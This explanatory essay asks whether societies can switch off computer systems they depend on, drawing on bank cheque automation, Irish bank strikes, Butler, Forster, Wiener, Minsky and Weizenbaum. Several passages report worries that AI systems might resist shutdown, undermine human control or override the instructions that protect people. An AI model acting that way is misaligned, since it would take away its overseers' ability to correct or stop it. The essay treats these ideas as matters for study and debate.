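# Whether societies can disconnect computer systems once they depend on them

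## What does it mean for a society to disconnect a computer system?

Disconnecting a computer system means taking it out of use, whether or not anything replaces it. This is easy for one machine in one office. It becomes difficult when a bank, a ministry or an army depends on the system, meaning the institution can no longer do its work at an acceptable level without it. American banks began moving their bookkeeping to computers in the late 1950s. By 1970 at least one prominent computer scientist was warning that a country might not be able to switch such systems off.

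Brad Darrach visited a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California for his article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. He raised the obvious objection to fears about clever machines: "Why not just unplug the thing if it got out of hand?" Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology replied that switching off a system that a country's defence or whole economy ran on "is like cutting off its food supply". He added that the Russians, some three years behind in artificial intelligence, would then have the United States at their mercy.

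Darrach's question leaves out most of what we would need to know to answer it, including whether "the thing" is one computer or every computer of its kind, whether it stays off for an hour or for good, whether its owners get any warning, and who or what does the work afterwards. An airline losing its booking computer for an hour and a country giving up computers altogether both count as disconnection, but we can learn very little about the second case from the first.

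### The computers and the people

The computers in question were mostly mainframes, large general-purpose machines that each filled several cabinets and that an organisation bought or rented for its departments to share. The origin of the name is uncertain. The Computer History Museum's *The First Mainframes* suggests that it referred to the frames of the machine. Until the 1980s, according to *The origin and unexpected evolution of the word "mainframe"* (2025), people also used it for the main box of a much smaller computer. Only institutions could afford a mainframe. Gray (1979), in *Computers in the Federal Government*, put the monthly rent of the smallest general-purpose models at $1,250 to $2,500 and that of the largest at $100,000 to $200,000. The US government had about 5,300 computers in fiscal 1970, including minicomputers, and the Department of Defense held some 60 per cent of them,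 according to the National Bureau of Standards' earlier edition of the same survey. But the government's share of all American computers by value was only about 13 per cent. Private firms had most of the rest, and by 1975 the largest users were business, trade and manufacturing.

Four computer scientists appear repeatedly in the argument over these machines. Minsky, who was 42 when Darrach interviewed him, helped found artificial intelligence and worked at Project MAC, MIT's computing laboratory. John McCarthy gave the field its name and ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University. Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, built up Britain's main research group in the field, at Edinburgh. Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated conversation, and later became the field's best-known critic from within.

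Weizenbaum knew first-hand how an institution comes to depend on a computer. Spicer (2023) notes in *ERMA Can Do It!* that, a few years before ELIZA, Weizenbaum had worked on the software for ERMA, the system that automated cheque handling at Bank of America.

### A bank that clears its cheques by computer

A bank clears a cheque by presenting it to the bank it was drawn on and collecting the money. In the early 1950s, clerks did this work. An experienced bookkeeper could post 245 accounts in an hour, by Spicer's account, and Bank of America's branches had to close at two or three in the afternoon to finish the day's paperwork. The Stanford Research Institute designed a computer to do the job, and General Electric re-engineered it and delivered the first production machine in 1959. By 1966, twelve regional centres served all but 21 of Bank of America's 900 branches and handled more than 750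 million cheques a year.

Sources disagree about ERMA's speed. Spicer says it processed 33,000 accounts in about an hour, the time a person needed for 250, while SRI's *A system to provide automated handling of personal checking accounts* gives 50,000 accounts for a whole day in 1959. Federal Reserve History's *Check Payments* (2023) offers a more reliable comparison because both its figures measure cheques per hour. Around 1950, one operator at a mechanical machine could sort and list 1,300 cheques an hour. From 1961, once computers could read account details in magnetic ink, the figure rose to 33,000.

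A hypothetical bank that receives 260,000 cheques a day would need 25 operators to process them in an eight-hour shift with the older machines, but only one with magnetic ink.

If the computer stops, the bank has only its fallback, which is the people, records and procedures that can carry the work while the system is off. Here, the fallback would be any mechanical machines still in the building, staff who remember how to run them, and cheques that a person can read. The bank's manual capacity is the amount of work the fallback can handle per day. If the bank has kept five of the 25 operators and their machines, its manual capacity is 52,000 cheques a day. The other 208,000 go into the backlog, which is the work that has arrived during the outage and is still undone. The backlog grows each day until the computer comes back.

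The same computer can therefore leave one bank dependent and another not. A bank that keeps all 25 operators on the payroll pays heavily but can switch the computer off whenever it likes. A bank with five can do so only if its customers will accept a fifth of the service. The definition of dependence relies on an "acceptable level" of work, which is not a technical fact, because what people will accept changes with how long the trouble lasts and whether they have any choice.

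The trouble can also spread beyond the bank. Coupling is the degree to which a stop in one system stops others. A shopkeeper who cannot collect on a customer's cheque may be unable to pay a supplier, even though the computers at the supplier's bank are working. The fallback can be coupled to other systems too. Paper cheques had to be transported, so when the attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted transport in the United States, they also disrupted the movement of cheques. Federal Reserve History gives this as one of the reasons for the 2003 law that cleared the way for banks to exchange electronic images instead.

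### Kinds of disconnection

The effect of a disconnection depends heavily on how many machines stop. If one of Bank of America's twelve centres had failed, the other eleven could in principle have processed its cheques, provided they had spare machine hours. If all twelve had failed, the bank would have had no other centre to use. Many machines stopping at once was a real danger because one manufacturer, IBM, held 70 to 80 per cent of mainframe sales in the late 1960s, according to the website History of Computer Communications. A defect or court order that affected all of IBM's machines would have affected most of the mainframes in the country.

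Duration is harder to reason about, because a fallback may improve with practice for some weeks and still be heading for failure. Some useful evidence comes from Ireland in 1970, when an industrial dispute unrelated to computers closed most of the country's banks from May to November. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) describes how people went on writing cheques and treated them as IOUs. Department stores cashed them, as did publicans, who had an informed view of their regulars' finances. An estimated ten million cheques, worth over £3,000 million, changed hands without clearing. *Money and Credit* (Krueger, 2018) argues that this arrangement could not have lasted, because the stock of unsettled cheques could only rise, along with the risk to everyone holding them, and the economy would have suffered once people had moved to protect themselves. But for an earlier Irish bank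 strike, which lasted three months in 1966, *Banks and the Economy* (Horgan, Kenny and Lennard, 2026) finds that most of its monthly indicators were worse in May and June than later on, and takes this as a sign that people were learning to cope.

Disconnections also differ in how much warning they give. A sudden outage leaves no time to prepare, whereas a planned withdrawal takes place over a period that somebody has chosen. Cheque processing at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, shows how much this can matter. The Federal Reserve handled 4 billion cheques in 1960, when it was still testing magnetic ink, and 8 billion in 1970. At the old rate of 1,300 cheques an hour per operator, sorting the 1970 volume would have taken about 6.2 million hours, or some 3,100 operators working 2,000 hours a year each. This is a rough estimate, and too low if many cheques needed sorting more than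 once. Still, the Federal Reserve employed about 7,500 people in cheque processing at the peak in 1974. A return to mechanical sorting therefore looks expensive but plausible given a few years to recruit staff and order machines, whereas an overnight return would have been hopeless without either.

Disconnection can mean replacement, in which another computer system takes over the work, or reversion, in which people go back to doing it without a computer. This distinction may be the most important one. Replacement is routine. Bank of America ran ERMA into the 1970s and could switch it off without showing that the bank could operate without computers, because newer computers were already doing the work. The claim that a society cannot disconnect its computers must therefore be about reversion, or about removing a whole class of system that has no substitute.

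### Costly, ruinous or impossible

People who say that a society "cannot" switch off a system may mean that doing so would be costly, that it would cause a breakdown, or that it is impossible. These claims need very different evidence, and writers shift between them without saying so. Darrach called American dependence on computers "by now irreversible" and supported this with a list of industries that would face "complete breakdown" if somebody disconnected their computers. Even if he was right about the breakdown, that doesn't show the dependence is irreversible, because an institution that would collapse if its computers went off tonight might manage well without them after ten years of preparation.

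Minsky's remark about the Russians is about yet another problem, the disadvantage of switching off computers when a rival does not. That disadvantage would remain even if every American bank could go back to ledgers without difficulty, but most of it would disappear if both sides switched off together.

The Irish bank closures help to distinguish harm from breakdown. In 1970 the economy "did not implode", in Norman and Zimmerman's words, but it was harmed. Sixty per cent of firms had to divert staff to keep their finances going. A building contractor with ten employees said he would otherwise have been hiring thirty. Some holders of British government bonds did not receive their dividends because the register of owners was locked in the Bank of Ireland's vaults, a dependency few would have predicted. The banks reopened in mid-November, but business did not return to normal until early 1971.

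There are better measurements for 1966. Horgan and colleagues report that Irish output grew by 0.8 per cent that year, against an average of 4 per cent over the previous five, and that electricity production fell by 8.6 per cent in the first month of the strike. They acknowledge that a single episode cannot rule out other causes for the slowdown. But they criticise popular accounts for assuming that the strike did no harm because the economy didn't collapse: "Surviving is a low bar for an economy that was thriving." There is also disagreement over what a 1978 study by the economist Antoin Murphy found about retail sales in 1970. Norman and Zimmerman cite it as finding no evidence of harm, while Horgan and colleagues cite it as finding sales well below what he would otherwise have expected.

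Ireland lost its banks while its telephones, power stations and shops kept working, and the shops were a large part of what replaced the banks. Its experience is therefore limited evidence about the case Darrach had in mind, in which all of these fail at once.

The claim that disconnection is impossible is the hardest to support, though it still has defenders. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of human skill in a society that delegates work to artificial intelligence (AI). It concludes that a civilisation which has fully delegated a capability, and then loses the AI, cannot recover that capability through policy alone. The paper stresses that this irreversibility follows from the mathematics, but the result depends on one assumption about learning. The model multiplies the rate at which people regain a skill by the skill they still have, so a society with almost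 none regains it extremely slowly. This assumption is reasonable for a craft that passes only from master to apprentice, but it fits less well where manuals survive or a neighbouring country still has people who can teach. The model also suggests a modest precaution, since keeping a fifth of tasks free of AI preserves 92 per cent more skill than the baseline in one of the cases the paper examines.

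### When the machine is the obstacle

All of this assumes that a computer stops when someone switches it off. Other research asks whether a sufficiently capable machine might prevent its operators from switching it off. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) marks this difference with the terms "passive" and "active" loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop exercising real oversight, because the systems are too fast or opaque to check or because people trust them. In active loss of control, the systems themselves behave in ways that undermine human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds competitive pressure to the causes of the passive kind but studies the active kind, which the *International AI Safety Report* says has received more attention from researchers.

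Whether societies can disconnect the systems they depend on remains an open question even if the machines are obedient. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the existing case for thinking malfunctioning AI agents would be hard to shut down needs substantial further assumptions and evidence. Even if he is right, the bank with five operators is no better off, because its computer was never going to resist. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly observe that the technical ability to stop a system can exist alongside strong pressure to keep it running.

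Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined some 1,200 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, sometimes the technical means was missing and sometimes the legal power to use it. The paper also describes a stop that followed an unpublished order whose legal basis the US government had not stated. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, then restored access in stages up to 1 July. This case is weak evidence about dependence because the model on general release had been available for three days, hardly long enough for any institution to have dismantled what it had used before.

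## Who first argued that computers could not be switched off?

The worry that people might become unable to give up their machines is older than the computer. Samuel Butler described it in 1872, with steam engines in mind. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, warned that people might fail to stop a computer in time, but for a reason unrelated to dependence. Minsky's argument in *Life* ten years later combined a country's dependence on its computers with the danger from a rival that kept its own.

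### Steam engines and the Machine

Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a traveller who finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. It grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article Butler wrote in New Zealand for a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius. Some five hundred years before the traveller arrives, a learned treatise convinced the Erewhonians that machines were evolving and would one day rule them. Its writer fears how fast machines are improving, rather than any machine that already exists.

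He also has a theory of why people cannot give machines up. He argues that if steam power suddenly vanished, people would not simply return to their earlier way of life, because steam has allowed their numbers to grow. There would be "a general break-up and time of anarchy", as if the population had doubled and the food supply had not. This explains what Darrach only asserts. Once a society uses a machine to do more than it did before, the old methods fall short even if everyone remembers them. The Federal Reserve was in this position by 1970, when it had twice as many cheques to sort as in 1960.

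Butler's imaginary author also sees that people can replace machines more easily than they can give them up. Machines "bear no malice" when people scrap one kind to build a better one, he writes, but they punish people who neglect them, make do with inferior ones, or destroy them without replacing them. He describes an engine driver who can stop his train at any moment but in practice has no say in when he does, because he will only choose to stop at points that other people have fixed or when something blocks the line.

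The treatise ends by proposing that people, who cannot live without any machines at all, destroy as many as they can spare, and soon, because waiting will make it worse. The Erewhonians agree. After years of arguing over whether to spare a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, they get rid of every invention of the previous 271 years. The civil wars over the question are said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists win them by using every modern weapon available and inventing several more. Butler treats this as a joke, but it also illustrates Minsky's problem of the rival, in which a side that gives up its machines first will probably lose to one that hasn't. By the time the traveller arrives, people have long been used to the change and keep the surviving machines in museums.

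In Butler's story, disconnection is possible but ruinous, and centuries later hardly anyone regrets it. The story is not evidence about real societies, but it separates the harm done by the change from the condition people end up in, two things that later writers often confuse.

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a single worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light, music and conversation. Nobody tries to switch it off, but it starts to fail. The music develops odd gasping sounds, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bath water stinks. Each time, people complain and then get used to it. When their beds stop appearing, they complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Finally the communication system stops everywhere without warning, the light and air fail,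 and the inhabitants die in the tunnels.

Forster's people have lost their fallback in two ways. First, nobody understands the whole Machine anymore. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. During the crisis, the inhabitants of Sumatra have to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France. Second, the authorities had abolished respirators years earlier, though people needed them to visit the surface. The decision seemed harmless at the time and only a few lecturers objected, but in the last hours people in the tunnels scream for respirators.

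The "acceptable level" of work in the definition of dependence can fall as people learn to put up with less, and that can be dangerous. In *The Machine Stops*, it is why nobody acts while the faults are still small. Forster's case is deliberately extreme, with one machine for everything, no second supplier and every part coupled to every other. Even so, he leaves a few survivors, exiles on the surface who never relied on the Machine or who learned to do without it.

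### Turning off the power

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, talked about switching off computers in a BBC radio broadcast on 15 May 1951. His subject was whether digital computers could think. He said that if they could, they might think better than people do. Even if people could keep such machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, humans "should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote".

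Turing mentioned the off switch but did not argue that it would fail. In another talk from about the same time, he expected machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*, but did not explain why nobody would cut the power. Dependence on computers was not yet much of a concern either. Turing told his radio listeners that a mathematician planned the computer's whole procedure for each calculation in advance.

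In this line of writers, Wiener (1960) was the first to argue in detail about computers and the off switch. He did so in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a *Science* article based on a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. Wiener thought the public was too quick to dismiss Butler, assuming that only what people put into a machine can come out of it and that its owners can therefore step in at any time. He pointed to an IBM checkers (draughts) program that learned from its past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who had written it.

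Wiener argued that, within a limited range, machines work much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. To stop it usefully, they need both a working switch and the knowledge that it is time to use it, and that knowledge may come too late. Wiener compared the situation to locomotor ataxia, in which the patient's muscles are sound but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

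That owner does not depend on his machine the way Bank of America depended on ERMA, since stopping it would have saved him. A machine can be hard to stop because it is fast, even if nobody needs it. Dependence is a separate problem, and it can make even a machine that everybody understands hard to stop. The two problems make each other worse. An institution that learns late that something is wrong has less time to hire staff and find the old ledgers, so it faces a sudden outage when it could have planned a withdrawal.

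Wiener also thought that learning machines would probably one day control the launching of weapons in a "push-button war". Nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, a machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should make sure beforehand that it has the right purpose. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert set a similar condition for the use of computers ten years later.

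In the 1961 edition of his book *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener addressed an objection he evidently heard often, that learning machines pose no new danger because "we can turn them off when we feel like it". He asked, "But can we?" His answer was again about information, because someone has to know whether the danger point has come. The passage is included in Goodreads' *Cybernetics Quotes*.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will of its own, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

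Samuel's point that the machine has no will is a good answer to Butler's treatise but a weaker one to Wiener, because the bottle factory has no will either and does precisely what its owner asked. Samuel later gave some support to Wiener's point about speed. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article (Burck, 1964), reports his explanation that the program beat him because in a few seconds it could make a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Somebody supervising such a machine could decide in time whether to stop it only if checking its work were far quicker than doing it. That may be true for some kinds of work, but the machine's lack of will doesn't help to establish it.

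Samuel thought that events had supported him more than Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified". He noted that people had mainly used computers to store and process information, which Wiener had thought beyond them in 1952, and that the fully automatic factory had yet to arrive. This helps to explain why Wiener's warnings fit so poorly with what happened in banks. Institutions such as Bank of America came to rely on computers through ordinary record-keeping, where the machines were fast but it was fairly clear what they were supposed to do.

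### The point of no return

The claim that a country already relied too heavily on its computers to go back came from journalists. In the spring of 1961, according to Rough Type's *The machines are taking over*, Warren R. Young told readers of *Life* that the American economy was "approaching the point of no return in its reliance on computers". Young listed many jobs that computers were taking over or soon would, in factories, engineering, finance and middle management. The list showed that computers were spreading, but not that a firm which had bought one could no longer manage without it.

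Three years later Burck described a different way of becoming dependent. He included among the common fears about computers that their neat, clean decisions might "beguile men into abdicating" important decisions, including moral and social ones. People could come to depend in this way even on a computer that was replaceable and not especially good at the job, as long as they found it easier to let it decide. By 1968 the theme was familiar enough for a student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*, to make fun of it. In the article *If What We Say Is What We Mean*, De Saint Phalle put the number of computers in America at 45,000 and suggested that they had protected themselves by "making themselves indispensable" to research.

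Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints a passage in which Minsky predicted a rapid evolution once programs could improve themselves, and left open whether people "could retain some sort of control of the machines". He discusses machines becoming cleverer than people, but not the possibility that people might need them.

### What *Life* printed in 1970

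*Life* first described the point of no return as "approaching", and nine years later it called the dependence "by now irreversible". Darrach reaches the subject late in an article that is mostly about a robot. He presents the dependence as an even greater danger than the one that worried Herbert Simon, another founder of artificial intelligence, who thought that people freed from work might succumb to "the diseases of leisure".

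According to Darrach, disconnecting the computers would instantly disrupt many American industries and businesses and threaten them with complete breakdown. He says the same of the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail, food distribution systems and "the big government bureaucracies". He adds that Western Europe and the Soviet Union would be in almost as much trouble. His list omits the armed forces and doesn't name banks, though he may have counted banks among the businesses.

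Darrach says that doctors were starting to rely on computers for diagnosis and for care after operations. He reports that experts in artificial intelligence believed planners in industry and government would gradually give computers "nearly complete control" of the national economy, and perhaps the world economy, as it became too complicated for them. In his forecast, the Department of Defense might have to let machines plan strategy and tactics for the sake of efficiency, economy and speed of reaction. Diplomats would in time defer to computers that predicted Russian policy by simulating the entire Soviet state, including the personalities, "or the computers", in power there.

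Minsky said there was no guarantee that such machines would look after human interests unless people provided one, and that this would be hard. Programmers could instruct a computer to test important decisions for their value to human beings. But a computer that could write its own programs could presumably write one that cancelled the instruction, even without malice. Minsky and his colleagues at Project MAC also expected computers to design better computers, which would design better ones still. Darrach then asked why nobody would just unplug the computer, and Minsky gave his answers about the food supply and the Russians.

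People who retell the exchange often stop there. In the next sentence of his article, Darrach reports that Minsky and Papert thought people would have to solve the problem of control before putting computers in charge of "systems essential to society's survival". Otherwise, a computer running the economy or the nuclear defences might put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations and destroy the social order, or humanity. Minsky said that once computers had control "we might never get it back", and that he had warned the Pentagon, which paid for most of the research, "again and again".

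Near the end of the article, Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, suggests a further obstacle. He told Darrach that if people and intelligent machines ever came into conflict, his loyalty would go to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise". Someone who feels that way might leave the machine running even with a working switch, good information and a full set of paper ledgers.

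### The argument step by step

Darrach never sets the argument out in order, and its parts come from different people. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. American industry, public utilities and government would face breakdown if somebody disconnected their computers. (About 1970. This is Darrach's claim.)
2. The pursuit of efficiency, savings and speed will lead people to hand economic planning and military strategy to computers as well. (About the future. Darrach, partly on the authority of unnamed experts.)
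3. A computer capable of such work might override the instructions that protect people, and might be too complex for anyone to monitor. (About the future, though Darrach says that the larger computers of 1970 were already hard to monitor. The reasoning comes mainly from Minsky and Project MAC.)
4. Switching off a computer that defended the country or ran its economy would be like cutting off the food supply. (About the future. Minsky.)
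5. A rival with its own system would then have the country at its mercy. (About the future, but based on Minsky's estimate that in 1970 the Russians were about three years behind.)
6. Unplugging will therefore not be a usable remedy once such a computer is in charge, so people must solve the problem of control first. (The conclusion. Minsky and Papert are Darrach's source for the need to solve control first.)

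Only the claim about breakdown is wholly about the computers of 1970, and the conclusion doesn't need it. Minsky could have been right about later computers even if Americans could have done without every computer they had that year. The list does make the forecast easier to believe, since people who already use computers in the telephone network and the mail may well let them into the Treasury. But it also blurs the difference between depending on a computer and putting it in charge. A food distributor may be unable to make its deliveries without a computer that tracks stock, and still decide for itself where the food goes. Minsky and Papert were talking about computers that make the decisions. Leaving out that condition while keeping Darrach's list turns their warning about what to settle in advance into a claim that it is already too late.

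The comparison with food is inconclusive because it depends on whether people can still do the computer's work. A country can survive without deliveries while its stores last, and trained staff serve the same purpose when a computer is switched off. If the Treasury had kept its economists and they had stayed in practice, switching off the computer that ran the economy might make planning slower and worse for a while. The comparison might be fair if the Treasury had dismissed them twenty years earlier. Minsky does not say in the article which he expects.

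His argument about the Russians has a similar gap. He estimates that they would have nothing equivalent until about three years after the Americans. If the United States switched off its system during that time, it would give up a lead. It would be at the Russians' mercy only if its own officers could no longer run the defences, so this argument also depends on the fallback. Minsky's reason for wanting to switch off the American computer is that it has got out of hand, and he thinks that machines of this kind may be impossible to control. If so, once the Russians had an equivalent system, they might not be able to control theirs either. The argument works best if the Russian machine is good enough to win a war but still simple enough to obey orders. That is possible, especially if it is three years behind, but Minsky doesn't make that case. The rivalry argument still has some value, because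 a government that believed it would be reluctant to switch off whether or not it was true. Actual cases can show how governments behave when they consider giving up a system that a rival keeps.

### How much weight the article can bear

The *Life* article is good evidence that a mass-circulation magazine put these ideas before the American public in 1970, but it has serious weaknesses as evidence that they were true. Darrach writes vividly, describing his gooseflesh at the thought that a robot is thinking what he is thinking. He also credits one of the best-known results in the theory of computing to "Ronald Turing" instead of Alan Turing. Anybody in the field would have caught this small mistake, so it seems unlikely that a specialist read the text before it went to press.

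The forecasts went far beyond anything Darrach saw. The robot he watched could push a block off a platform, and it understood about 100 words of written English. The closest thing in the article to a computer running an economy is a program that imitated how one banker chose stocks for trust accounts. It picked the same stock as the banker in 21 of 25 cases. That was impressive for the time, but choosing stocks by one man's known criteria is much simpler than managing a nation's budget.

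Minsky's timetable also deserves caution. In 1970 he told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. Others in the field thought fifteen years more likely. But Burck had reported in 1964 that Minsky expected computers to be smarter than people "in many ways" in thirty years, or around 1994. The two predictions are not about quite the same thing, but Minsky's expected date seems to have moved sixteen to twenty-one years earlier after six years of research. Most of the premises about future machines depend on such machines being built.

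Darrach says that many computer scientists regarded talk of autonomous computers as "cybernetic hoopla", though he dismisses most of them as engineers preoccupied with hardware. He quotes no one, for or against, on the claim about dependence. He gives the list of industries without a source, names no company or agency on it, and cites no one who ran a power grid or sorted the mail. He also doesn't say how long any of these industries could have carried on by hand.

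## Were computers indispensable by the 1970s, or had institutions made them so?

Darrach's claim about the computers of 1970 is partly true by definition, since he says that industries and bureaucracies would face breakdown without "the computers they depend on". We still have to ask whether the telephone network and the mail really depended on their computers, and how that dependence developed.

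Joseph Weizenbaum was interested in how society had come to depend on computers. He agreed with Darrach that suddenly losing all of them would be terrible, but he didn't think this proved that society had needed them in the first place.

### The tautology

Weizenbaum makes his argument in the first chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976; in Portuguese, *Computadores, Ferramentas, e Razão Humana*, Weizenbaum, 1991). He starts with a claim he attributes to American managers and technical experts, that the computer had arrived just in time to prevent a catastrophe. Without it, they said, the banks could not have found enough staff, the armed forces could not have supplied and communicated with troops worldwide, and the stock and commodity exchanges could not have kept trading.

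Weizenbaum replies first with the Second World War, when the United States turned much of its industry over to equipping, feeding and moving vast armies, and built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, all without digital computers. He thinks the bomb probably took more calculation than astronomers had done in history up to then, and that managing the project was as big a job as managing the Apollo moon programme. Yet he supposes most people in the 1970s believed that nobody could have managed Apollo without computers. He is sure that if the Manhattan Project had had modern computers, its engineers would have sworn they needed them too.

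The war is good evidence that people overestimate their need for tools they are used to, but it is weaker evidence about banks. A government at war can conscript and ration, and a bank president cannot. The volume of work was also much smaller during the war. Americans wrote 4 billion cheques in 1943, according to Time's *The Machines Take Over*, and about 21.5 billion in 1970.

Weizenbaum then concedes that the belief in the computer's indispensability is not entirely wrong. Once people have built a computer deeply enough into the vital parts of a structure, they cannot take it out "without fatally impairing the whole structure". He calls this "virtually a tautology", but a useful one, because it reminds us that introducing computers into a complex activity "may constitute an irreversible commitment". (The English wording is in an essay that the technology writer Nicholas Carr wrote after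 Weizenbaum's death, *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008).)

The argument depends on what counts as the structure. A bank in 1975 is a different structure from the same bank in 1955, because it has opened branches, promised services and let staff go on the assumption that it will have a computer. Even if the 1975 bank would fail without one, that doesn't tell us what the 1955 bank would have become if nobody had offered it a computer. It might have collapsed, or it might have become another kind of bank, perhaps with fewer branches and more expensive cheques, that was still in business twenty years later and had never needed a computer.

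Weizenbaum argues that computers became essential because of their "enthusiastic, uncritical embrace" by government and business, and then only to a society that computers had helped to shape. He says banks, exchanges and large manufacturers would not have collapsed if the computer had not arrived, though they could not have developed as they did.

Weizenbaum agrees with Darrach about what would happen if every computer suddenly vanished. He expects great confusion in much of the industrialised and militarised world, and possibly utter chaos, but gives no more evidence than Darrach does. His tautology doesn't show that the commitment is irreversible either, because it covers only the case where the computer is removed and everything else stays the same, and a planned withdrawal would change other things too. Weizenbaum says only that the commitment "may" be irreversible, and the tautology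 can't support a stronger claim.

### The essay of 1972

Four years before the book, Weizenbaum had made fun of the idea that computers saved society. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an essay in *Science*, begins with a recipe for the typical article on the subject. The writer lists the good things computers have done, often adding that without them "the social order would already have collapsed". The writer then mentions a few dangers, such as the threat to privacy from large data banks, assures readers that better technology will take care of them, and ends by asking for more research money.

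Weizenbaum himself thought computers had affected society far less than the mass media suggested. He granted that space travel would have been impossible without them. His later doubts about Apollo don't contradict this, because they concern managing the programme rather than flying the spacecraft. But he thought much of the computer industry served only itself, like islanders who make a living by taking in each other's laundry. Airline reservation systems and computerised hospitals served a tiny and mostly affluent part of the population.

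Weizenbaum's remark about airlines doesn't answer Darrach. An airline may be unable to sell seats without its reservation computer even if most Americans never fly. The example is also convenient, because it leaves out cheque clearing, which Weizenbaum had helped to automate and which affected everyone with a cheque account.

Later in the same essay, Weizenbaum comes much closer to Darrach's position. He says that teams of programmers spend years building gigantic systems, and that most of them have moved on by the time anyone uses the result. Nobody then understands the whole system, as Wiener had predicted, and any substantial change is likely to stop it working. Weizenbaum gives the example of the operating systems on certain large computers, which nobody likes but nobody can get rid of because "too many people have become dependent on them." He worries more about systems that help make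 decisions, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam, and thinks that people cannot abandon such systems past a certain threshold.

Society could have never needed computers and still have trouble giving them up now. But Weizenbaum's example doesn't show that anyone is permanently stuck. A computing centre that hates its operating system can buy another and rewrite its programs, though the expense may stop most centres from doing so.

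### In time for what?

"Yes, the computer did arrive 'just in time,'" Weizenbaum wrote in the book, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Computer power conserves power* (2021). "But in time for what?" He answered that it arrived in time to save social and political institutions that would otherwise have had to change, or might have failed.

Weizenbaum thought that many organisations in the 1950s were reaching the limit of how fast their people could pass information to one another. Such an organisation can buy a computer, but it can also reorganise itself, change the task, or decide that the task isn't worth doing. Weizenbaum complained that managers chose the computer without seriously considering the alternatives. This is why he could write that "there has been no computer revolution", a line quoted in The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I*. He measured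 revolutions by how deeply they changed society.

Car manufacturing is one of his better examples. Manufacturers used computers to route parts to the assembly line so that customers could choose among millions of trivially different cars. They could have offered a hundred models that really differed, or the country could have put more effort into buses and trains. Computers may well have been indispensable for building so many variants, but the manufacturers had chosen to offer them.

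Weizenbaum is less convincing on welfare. Government agencies used computers to run welfare centrally and to check millions of recipients for fraud. He suggests that neighbourhood offices could have relied on human judgement instead, or that a negative income tax, which pays people with low incomes instead of taxing them, might have removed much of the need for welfare. Local offices would probably have needed fewer computers, but a negative income tax might have needed more, since the tax authority would have had to track the incomes of people previously too poor to pay tax.

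Weizenbaum says many firms installed computers after finding they could manage without them, which would be the strongest evidence for his case. In the first decade of business computing, managers often decided to buy a computer on flimsy grounds and then analysed their operations to find work for it. According to the passage in *Computer power conserves power*, these studies found ways to improve operations, sometimes radically, without a computer in "a great many cases", but firms often installed one anyway for "fashion or prestige". This is plausible, and he was well placed to know, but it is a general impression and hard to check.

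### The bank Weizenbaum helped to automate

We can check Weizenbaum's claims about banks because he worked on ERMA, one of the main examples. In an interview with Lee, *GE Computer Department Reunion* (1994), he recalled that he had been in charge of programming for ERMA at General Electric and had devised its instruction set, the basic operations the hardware could perform. He had doubted that anyone could build the cheque sorter, since cheques came in different sizes and customers crumpled them, stapled them and left them in the laundry. When the prototype was ready, the president of General Electric crumpled a cheque, stepped on it and put it back in the pile, and it still went through the sorter.

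In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron, who interviewed him for an MIT student newspaper, that he had worried "not in the slightest" about the social effects of this work while doing it, because the problems were hard and solving them was too much fun. By 1985, though, he saw the computer as "a fundamentally conservative force", and gave banking as an example. Without computers, he said, the growing number of cheques might have forced banks to decentralise or organise themselves by region. Computers let banks handle the cheques without a social invention of this kind.

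Bank of America's president, S. Clark Beise, disagreed, telling Time, "I knew we could never get enough people to do the paper work." *The development of the ERMA banking system* (Fisher and McKenney, 1993) also describes banks that could neither keep up with the cheques nor retain their bookkeepers.

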